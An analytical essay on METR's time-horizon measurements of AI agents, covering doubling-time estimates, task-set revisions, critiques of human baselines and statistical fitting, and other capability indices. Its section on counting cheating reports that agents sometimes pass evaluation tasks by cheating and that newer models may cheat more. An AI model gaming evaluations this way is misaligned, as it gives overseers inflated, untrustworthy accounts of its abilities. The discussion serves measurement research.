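Suppose four models come out ten months apart, with horizons of 4, 8, 128 and 256 minutes. Comparing only the first and last models gives six doublings in 30 months, or one every five months. A regression uses all four. Its slope is the sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) divided by the sum of (x − x̄)², where x is the date in months, y is log₂ of the horizon, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The slope is 110/500, or 0.22 doublings per month, which is a doubling time of 4.5 months. The jump between the second and third models makes the regression line steeper but doesn't affect the two-model calculation.

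A doubling time calculated from two models is also highly sensitive to errors in either model's measured time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 of about 4.9 hours, with a range from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. If we keep GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, the doubling time is 178 days at the bottom of that range and 132 days at the top, a difference of about a month and a half.

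Comparing consecutive models gives an even less reliable estimate of the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Taken alone, that pair implies a doubling time of less than two months. Commentators who compare each new model with the last one will regularly see what looks like a dramatic acceleration or a stall.

### Longer tasks and revised values

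METR replaced its first task set because models were becoming too capable for it to measure their horizons well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. An agent's horizon is easy to locate when the agent solves most of the shorter tasks and fails most of the longer ones. Once the agent also solves many of the longest tasks, the results give little indication of where its success rate drops below half.

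The new set has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours, up from 14. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute.

METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had a TH1.0 value. It left out some models because they were no longer available, others because they had been far from the best when they came out, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Any trend line that starts in 2019 must therefore rely on the older estimates for its first few years, which is another reason to treat the 196-day figure separately from the other two.

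Most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, but some of those intervals were wide. GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than half, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's rose less, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Neither model had changed, so we shouldn't read a gap between a TH1.0 value and a TH1.1 value as progress.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected the values again because it had made a mistake in regularisation, a penalty in the fitting procedure that keeps the curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. Lee's figure of three hours for GPT-5 and Metavert's 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 both date from after the correction.

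Recent models were probably the most affected because their 50% point lies near the length of the longest tasks in the set, where the shape of the curve matters most. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 20 hours if b is 0.86 and 40 hours if b is 0.6.

The correction matters less for the doubling time. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double about eight times in two years. Cutting the newest model's horizon by 20% removes a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days.

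Even the larger task set soon proved too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The limits are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central estimate of 12 hours literally. There are few very long tasks, and the human times for those are more often guessed than measured.

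Her caution also applies to the apparent acceleration in early 2026, which Lee notes owed a lot to this one model and could be a statistical artefact. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what TH1.1 can reliably measure. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Press accounts such as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported the horizon as "roughly 16 hours", but METR's figure is a lower bound. The true horizon could be much longer, so using 16 hours in a trend calculation will probably underestimate the growth.

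The chart also has gaps because METR tests the models it has time for. In the summer of 2026, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no published horizon. It warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### The November 2026 update

METR addressed this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The full title also says that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The paper focuses on the skills that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. It also reports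 that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

The reported doubling time across TH1.1 and the new set, TH2, is 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth in a year. In January, METR gave doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new figure lies between the two, so it is evidence that the fast trend has continued, but not that it has accelerated again.

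METR's first paper estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and the shorter estimates came from later models and data. A doubling time of 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast as that first estimate. Newsroom America makes the change look smaller than it was by stating that the original chart showed a doubling every four months.

Two task sets can be joined into one trend only if an hour represents the same amount of human work in both. Most of the older tasks have measured human times, but measuring times for tasks that take people weeks requires a great deal of labor. The 2,529 hours that people spent on the original study would cover only 25 attempts at a 100-hour task. If half of those failed, as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, METR would have about a dozen usable times. That would be enough for only a handful of tasks, so a set of very long tasks has to rely partly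 on estimates.

Errors in those estimates would affect the trend, because only recent models can do the longest tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons double 6.7 times in two years. If the long tasks that determine the newest models' horizons took people half as long as METR estimated, there would be one fewer doubling, and the doubling time would be 4.2 months. If the tasks took twice as long, it would be 3.1 months. Neither error would bring back the seven-month trend.

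### Tasks that need judgment

A harder problem is that longer tasks of the same kind still test the checkable skills that reinforcement learning improves most. METR therefore included some tasks where people have to judge the quality of the result.

In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers, who do this work themselves, found none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

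Newsroom America also reports that METR considers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". It doesn't explain how a design can be above the bar and still not be useful. One possible explanation is that the bar marks competent work, whereas a useful evaluation must also measure something that METR's staff can't already measure.

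The finding that "none were useful" would also mean less if METR's staff rejected most designs by people. In METR's earlier study of AI-written patches, maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Without a human rate for comparison, the finding is better evidence of how far the models are from meeting METR's needs than of how far they are from matching a skilled researcher.

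The two ratings show clear progress, but they have no unit, so they don't give a rate of progress. Converting them into a time horizon would require a set of tasks of different lengths that require judgment, and people who agreed on which results were good enough. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Results from inside OpenAI also suggest that METR's time horizons overstate what agents can do in everyday research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That would put their 50% horizon on this work at roughly two to four hours, or slightly less, which is several times shorter than the lower bound METR had given for Claude Mythos Preview in May. OpenAI used its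 own method to estimate task lengths, so the comparison is only rough.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The 3.6-month estimate covers software and research tasks with clear criteria for success. METR has evidence that models are also improving at tasks that depend on judgment, but no comparable estimate of how fast.

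## Whether the time-horizon trend survives its critics

METR's chart supports the claim that a particular model can do tasks of a particular length, and the claim that the length of tasks models can do doubles every few months. Either claim can be wrong while the other is right. Most critics dispute the first, and readers often assume that these critics have refuted the second as well.

Suppose METR lists a task at t minutes, but a better measurement would give c·tᵏ minutes. A model's corrected horizon is then

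log h_corrected = log c + k · log h.

Suppose the true time horizon is c × (measured horizon)^k, where c and k are constants. The constant c multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change the doubling time. The exponent k changes a measured doubling time of T to T/k. To refute the measured doubling time, a critic therefore has to show an error that changes with task length, or one that affects new models differently from old ones.

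### The people behind the human times

METR's human times come from a small and unusual group. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that the 140 engineers who timed the HCAST tasks came mainly through METR staff's professional contacts. He counts 286 successful completions for 97 tasks, about three per task, and calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalise from them. The 2026 task set is only slightly better, with about four attempts per task according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

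Witkin also objects that METR paid these engineers by the hour, which rewarded slow work. Bonuses partly offset this. On a task that took two hours on average, an engineer paid $80 an hour would earn an $80 bonus for succeeding (half the hourly rate times the average time) and another $160 for beating everyone else's time. Taking an extra hour would earn $80 but could forfeit the $160, so it paid only for people with little chance of being fastest.

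Well-qualified recruits probably work faster than the average engineer, which makes time horizons look too short, while hourly pay makes them look too long by rewarding slow work. Neither bias has an obvious effect on how fast horizons grow. Wages and bonuses both grow in proportion to a task's length, so any dawdling should lengthen short and long tasks by similar percentages.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original study, conceded part of the criticism in a January 2026 note for METR (2026). He still believed the core results but thought many people overstated their precision. The error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and were wider for the newest models.

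METR's main defence is that errors in the measured time horizon matter less when growth is steep. In 2025 it argued that even a tenfold error would change the arrival date of a given capability by only about two years. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months per doubling, or one year at the 3.6 months METR reported in November 2026.

That defence assumes the error is about the same size for short and long tasks, but the error from unfamiliarity with the software may be larger for long ones. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed, but knowing a code base can't save much time on a three-minute task. If it saved no time on short tasks and nine-tenths of the time on long ones, the horizon would have grown from 3.5 minutes to 32 minutes between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5,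 instead of to 320. That is 3.2 doublings in 986 days, or one every ten months instead of every five.

This is an extreme case, and METR defines its horizons by what a newcomer can do, so it isn't an error in METR's own terms. But it matters to anyone comparing AI with established staff. Settling the question would require completion times from people who know the software, on both short and long tasks.

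### Failed attempts and the November reanalysis

METR measures a task's length by averaging the times of only the successful human attempts, although people failed about half of the longer tasks. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR gives little weight to the failures because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. People who failed may therefore have given up on tasks they could have done. Even so, leaving out their attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

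METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. A reanalysis that ErnestScribbler published on 29 November 2026 estimates how much this matters. It accounts for failed attempts, averages based on very few people, and guessed times for tasks that nobody completed, and carries the resulting uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

Including the failures lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which is between a third and just over half of a doubling. Confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is less than two weeks on METR's estimate of 131 days.

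The reanalysis could not test whether the harder tasks were timed on more skilled people. If so, the times for long tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones, and the horizons of recent models are too short as well. If the long tasks would take twice as long for people like those timed on the short ones, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would fall from 151 days to 131. This bias would mean that METR has underestimated the pace, the opposite of the familiarity problem's effect. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

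The reanalysis is a blog post, and its author says AI wrote nearly all of the code, though the code is public. Its central finding is still credible because it is what we would expect from the structure of METR's method.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes the task harder for an AI system by the same amount, whether that time goes from three minutes to six or from three hours to six. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

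They used item-response theory, which test designers developed to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Each AI system j gets an ability αⱼ and each task i a difficulty θᵢ. If p is the chance that the system succeeds, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ − βθᵢ,

where β is the same for every system. A task's difficulty has three parts: one that depends on its human time, one that it shares with similar tasks, and one of its own. Two 20-minute tasks can therefore differ in difficulty, and the data determine by how much.

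METR's method would use a straight line for the part of a task's difficulty that depends on human time. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, which can bend to fit the results. They required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 3-minute one.

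Suppose three-minute tasks have a difficulty of 5, 30-minute tasks 5.5 and five-hour tasks 9, and a system has an even chance of completing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Raising its ability from 5 to 5.5 lengthens its horizon tenfold, from three minutes to 30. The next tenfold increase, to five hours, requires raising its ability by another 3.5 units, seven times as much. Both increases would cover the same distance on METR's chart.

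To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the groups of similar tasks into five sets, fitted their models on four and predicted the results on the fifth. The spline models were more accurate than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these systems' horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) had thought it fairly unlikely that letting difficulty differ from human time would move horizons that far. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods gave nearly the same horizons.

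The abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's numbers track ability even better than they track the human time they are supposed to represent. The chart therefore still shows a steady rise in estimated ability, although its labels in minutes are unreliable in the middle of the range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and neither method uses release dates to estimate a system's horizon.

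*BRIDGE* (2026) applied a similar method to several benchmarks and found that task difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. It estimated that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months. Pooling benchmarks may have smoothed out a bend specific to METR's tasks. *BRIDGE* supports the exponential trend, but it can't show that METR timed people correctly, because its own scale also depends on human completion times.

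Tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the same line. Horizons would jump after a small improvement if difficulty again barely rose with task length, and would stall if it rose steeply. The link between human time and difficulty can also be weak in other fields, as METR found on video-understanding tasks.

### Few long tasks

In 2025 the leading models had time horizons between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range.

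Running each task several times doesn't solve the problem. If an agent's attempts at a task were independent, METR's curve would predict that they would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83%. With a true success rate of 50%, 14 tasks tried eight times each would give a standard error of 5 percentage points if all 112 attempts were independent. If repeated attempts at a task always had the same result, there would be only 14 independent observations, and the standard error would be 13 points. The real figure is between the two, probably nearer to 13.

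The post also warns that the topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could improve its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between rival models, but a weaker objection to the trend, which is based on six years of models and on other data sets as well as these 14 tasks.

By early 2026 the shortage had moved to longer tasks. After METR's statistical correction of March 2026, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It was this wide because, as Lee notes, the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Measured from GPT-4, which came out about 35 months before Opus 4.6, the bottom of the interval gives a doubling time of 5.4 months and the top gives 3.5. Even 5.4 months is shorter than the seven months METR first reported, so the uncertainty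 is more about how much growth sped up than whether it did.

### How to count cheating

When METR's reviewers find that an agent has passed a task by cheating, they have to decide how to count the attempt. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails in three and cheats in three. With a slope of b = 0.6 in METR's curve, the choice gives these horizons:

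| How the three attempts count | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40% | 8 hours |
| Left out | 57% | 26 hours |
| As successes | 70% | 66 hours |

None of the three ways to score attempts in which the agent cheated is clearly right. Counting them as failures understates the agent's ability if it could have done the work honestly. Leaving them out assumes it would have succeeded as often on those attempts as on the others, although agents may cheat most on the tasks they can't do. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do.

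The curve is shallow near the end of the task set, so a modest difference in the success rate becomes an eightfold difference in the horizon. That is three doublings, or nearly a year of progress at the current rate. The rule for counting cheating would mostly affect the level of the horizon if every generation of models cheated equally often, but it also changes the apparent pace if newer models cheat more or cheat mainly on the longest tasks. A horizon for a model that often cheats means little unless the rule is reported with it.

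### Start dates and the shape of the curve

METR's estimate of the doubling time ranges from 89 to 196 days, depending on the start date. Changing the tasks had a smaller effect. On the original set, METR estimated 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024, and the 2026 set shortened both estimates by about a fifth. On the new set, the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of recent models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

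METR's researchers also tested whether the trivial one-step tasks they had added for the oldest models created the long trend. They left those tasks out, fitted a line to the models of 2023 to 2025, and extended it backwards. The line agreed with the trend since 2019.

Starting the trend at a recent date is reasonable if something changed then, and the spread of reinforcement learning and reasoning models may be such a change, but a later start leaves fewer models to fit. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January 2026 update, predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time showed no slowdown, but it depends on combining two task sets.

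Some observers think growth is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. There isn't enough data yet to know. If one doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, against eightfold with a constant doubling time. That difference is too small to detect with a single measurement when the error bars are a factor of two. After three years, growth would be 512-fold at the constant rate and nearly four-million-fold at the accelerating one, whose formula reaches infinity at 40 months.

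In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves to METR's 2026 data and found that all four described the data equally well. "They agree about the past but disagree strongly about the future," he wrote. The data therefore support estimates of how fast time horizons have grown, but a forecast several years ahead depends mostly on the curve the forecaster chose.

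*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for faster growth by comparing AI systems with people instead of using a fixed 50% success rate. Because people also fail more often on longer tasks, the post uses the task length up to which an AI system is more reliable than people, which is where their success curves cross. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The post estimates that AI would match people on tasks of any length in roughly 2026 or 2027.

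Most of this extra speed comes from geometry. Two lines with similar slopes cross far away, and a small rise in one moves the crossing point a long way. If b is the slope of the AI system's curve, b_H is the slope of the human one and both stay fixed, a doubling time of D for the 50% horizon becomes

D · (1 − b_H/b).

The doubling time falls from 6.8 months to 1.9 only if the human curve is 72% as steep as the AI curve. If people had failed long tasks less often, making their curve only 40% as steep, the doubling time would be 4.1 months. This measure depends on participants' attempts at long tasks, and METR doubts that they tried hard enough on those. Comparing AI with human reliability is a sound idea, but these data are too weak to give a trustworthy rate.

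### Half the time, or four times in five

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, makes the best-known objection to the 50% standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), he argues that reliability is the main weakness of these systems, and that a graph that requires only 50% success doesn't address it. He is right about the level of the time horizon, which is lower under a stricter standard. Naam's version of the chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours for 80% success, while METR's lower bound for 50% success is 16 hours.

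METR usually responds to doubts about the pace by pointing out that the 80% horizon has doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve for each model. If every model's curve had the same slope, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both would have to double at exactly the same rate.

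METR has tried a version with a shared slope, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicted unseen results better on 11 of their 12 measures. So the unusually flat curve that gave Claude Opus 4.5 a long 50% horizon and a short 80% horizon may have been partly noise. The finding also means that the 50% and 80% trends are not independent evidence.

Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A system that completes a one-hour task of typical difficulty 80% of the time may do worse on one-hour tasks chosen at random. Its success rate can't exceed 100%, so the hardest tasks lower the average more than the easiest raise it. At a 50% success rate, the two effects roughly cancel.

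A METR researcher replied that METR's method already comes close to measuring the time horizon on random tasks, because its curve is fitted to all the tasks. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's analysis gave a horizon of 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. The researcher couldn't explain why the 5-minute figure was so low, and the disagreement seems unresolved. It matters a great deal to a company deciding which jobs to give to AI, but it affects the estimated pace of progress only if the variation in task difficulty has changed over time or differs between short and long tasks.

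### Messier tasks and other benchmarks

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, as its own researchers acknowledge. Witkin cites five differences that their paper lists: a program can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, few tasks limit resources, a single mistake rarely does much harm, and the environment changes little unless the agent acts. METR turned these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to rate each task that takes a person at least a minute. None of the models in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

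The low score on messier tasks is a serious objection to the level of the time horizon, though the figure is from early 2025. Part of the gap between the messier and tidier halves may also reflect task length, unless both contained tasks of similar lengths. A low score in one year can't show how fast the score is rising. METR reported similar trends, with more noise, on various subsets of its tasks. Its later study of maintainers' verdicts is more direct evidence, but it couldn't establish whether the pace differed. OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate on company research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, so agents are improving at messy work too.

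Witkin also checked how many tasks might be in the models' training data. Of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the study, he could confirm 35. Eleven of these consisted of tasks with published solutions, and another ten of tasks that were public without their solutions. Contamination would make the measured horizons too long, but it would make growth look too fast only if newer models had memorised more. That is plausible for larger models, but Witkin's count doesn't test it.

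Defenders of the trend often reply that other benchmarks show the same pattern. In a comment at Transformer, which published his critique, Witkin answers that those benchmarks share METR's faults and that many rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans. He has a point about the guesses, since low ones for the easiest tasks helped produce METR's very short doubling time on SWE-bench Verified. Agreement among benchmarks is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at well-defined software tasks, but it adds little evidence about messier work, because the benchmarks leave out the same aspects of that work.

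### Whether the gains were bought

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different concern, about running costs. A model can often do better by writing more intermediate working or making more attempts, but both cost money. If newer models reach longer horizons mainly through higher spending on each task, the chart partly shows a rise in spending.

Longer tasks should cost more, so a higher cost per task isn't enough to prove this. The agent's cost should be compared with the wages of a person doing the same work. Suppose an agent costs 5% as much as a person on tasks at its horizon. If the cost and the horizon both double every four months, the ratio will stay at 5%. If the cost doubles every three months instead, the ratio will double once a year, and the agent will cost as much as the person in a little over four years. The horizon would still be growing exponentially, but the gains would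 have stopped being useful to an employer well before then.

Ord's concern is therefore compatible with METR's measurements, but it challenges the inference from "AI can do this task" to "AI will replace this labour". Researchers can separate the effect of better models from that of bigger budgets by giving each generation the same budget per hour of human work and checking whether the horizon still doubles as quickly. METR's chart plots horizons against release dates and doesn't show cost, so it isn't enough on its own to separate these effects. Marcus similarly credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and scaffolds. Those gains are real for users, but they won't necessarily continue at the rate at which the models themselves improve.

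### What each caveat changes

The table separates effects on the level of a horizon from effects on the doubling time. Only a few of the objections could change the doubling time by much, with some lengthening it and others shortening it.

| Caveat | Effect on level | Effect on doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Few and unrepresentative people | Up to 2.3 times either way | Under 10% in the reanalysis |
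| Failed human attempts left out | Including them lengthens horizons by 28% to 47% | Under 10% in the reanalysis |
| Stronger people may have timed harder tasks | Recent horizons too short | Untested; true growth would be faster |
| People new to the software | Up to ten times too long, compared with experts | None if the gap is the same at all lengths; slower growth if it widens on long tasks |
| Flat difficulty from 2 to 30 minutes | Mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes | Leaves the long-run trend in ability almost unchanged |
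| Few long tasks | 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.5 to 5.4 months, measured from GPT-4 |
| Counting of cheating | Eightfold in the invented example | Matters if newer models cheat more |
| Start date | None | 89 to 196 days |
| Exponential or faster | Little for past models | Small so far, enormous in long forecasts |
| 80% success instead of 50% | Often four to six times shorter; Moss argues for much more | Similar, partly because both come from one curve |
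| Messier tasks | Much lower success | Not established |
| Possible contamination | Horizons too long | Faster apparent growth if newer models memorise more |
| Rising running costs | Depends on the budget allowed | Unknown without a fixed-budget trend |

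## Other measures of speed

Most objections to METR's chart concern its tasks and the people who timed them, so measures that rely on neither are a useful check on the pace of progress. Researchers have combined dozens of benchmarks into one score, estimated time horizons outside software, and examined an AI company's internal records. Nearly all of this evidence shows fast progress, and much of it shows that progress has accelerated. But the measures are less independent than they look, and the evidence for a further acceleration in 2026 comes mostly from data that isn't public.

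### One score from many benchmarks

No single benchmark can separate the models of 2022 from each other and also separate those of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking easy and hard benchmarks through the models that took both. It uses a form of item-response theory, the method Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the equation:

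score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models of similar capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

Suppose model A scores 27% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%. On a harder benchmark, B scores 27% and model C scores 88%. B is two units above the easy benchmark and one below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. That puts C six units above A, although the two models were never tested on the same benchmark. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that best fit the scores. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models,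 with most models tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, so the links between distant models can be weak.

The equation uses only the difference between C and D, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7.

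GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but it would have been 67% higher if Epoch had set the two models' scores at 30 and 50. A doubling of a model's ECI is therefore meaningless. At most, the index can show whether models gained more points in one period than in another.

### The acceleration of 2024

In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. A 40% acceleration would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

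The size of the ECI acceleration depends heavily on the estimate of the earlier trend. In Epoch's table, the best score barely rose between GPT-4 in March 2023 (125.8) and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 (127.3), then climbed to 154.0 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Using those three models alone, the later pace would be twelve times the earlier one, rather than 1.9 times. The early scores are also imprecise. GPT-4's confidence interval spans 18 points (114.6 to 132.7), more than the best score gained in a year at the later pace.

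Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

They then tested each curve by fitting it to the early results, comparing its predictions with the later ones, adding one more observation to the fit and repeating the process. Their main criterion was the average error over the next six months. This is a better test than closeness to past data, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

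Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The faster slope adds to gains every year it continues, while the jump adds to them only once. If models gain 16 points a year and also jump five points when a new method arrives, they gain 21 points in that year but only 16 in the next.

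Several other upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not establish a precise growth rate. It also could not isolate the cause, because developers began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Epoch also warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, where a program can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

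Lewis suggests that the acceleration could partly be an artefact of the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. He estimates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones. Epoch's equation allows for differences in discrimination, but it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. If they don't, the effect of switching to new benchmarks can be mistaken for a change in the models.

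METR's task set similarly combines single-step tasks with longer software tasks. Lewis finds that progress speeds up at about the point where models have mastered the single-step tasks, and he argues that the longer tasks separate models more sharply. The ECI and METR's horizons could therefore have the same distortion, which would make their agreement about 2024 weaker confirmation than it seems.

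Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The data would look the same if the models had really accelerated and the new benchmarks were more sensitive. The WeirdML results fit both his explanation and Epoch's, so they don't settle the question either.

### Horizons in other fields

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) used existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons outside METR's own task set. On science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming, horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Horizons for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

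A 40- to 100-fold gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI was three to four years further behind on screen-based tasks than on software, even though both were improving quickly. These estimates are rougher than METR's software horizons because most of the benchmarks lacked carefully measured human times.

In cybersecurity, estimates of the doubling time have shortened as new models have appeared. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives the institute's revised estimate of 4.7 months, and the newest models then did better than either trend predicted. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. These results are good evidence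 that the fast pace extends beyond METR's own tests, but not that it extends to work that depends on judgment, because cyber tasks, like METR's software tasks, have definite goals that a program can check.

### Converting points into doublings

The ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon rise together, so one can be converted into the other. Five ECI points correspond roughly to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The growth rates give a similar figure. The best ECI score rose by about 17 points a year between April 2024 and November 2025. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months, or three times a year, each doubling corresponded to between five and six points.

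The number of ECI points per doubling can differ quite a lot depending on which models are compared. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 24 ECI points apart, and their 50% horizons are 6.5 doublings apart, or 3.7 points per doubling. At that rate, a 20-point gain would mean a 42-fold longer horizon, compared with 16-fold at five points per doubling.

Converting ECI scores into time horizons is least reliable for the newest models, where it would be most useful. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump in ECI from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the 50% horizon. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, it estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and applying the same doublings to those limits gives a range of 38 to 479 hours for Mythos Preview.

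METR's own result for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound of 16 hours, so it can't be used to tell which of these is closest. The conversion also assumes that a relationship found on tasks lasting minutes or hours holds for tasks lasting weeks. This assumption is risky because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

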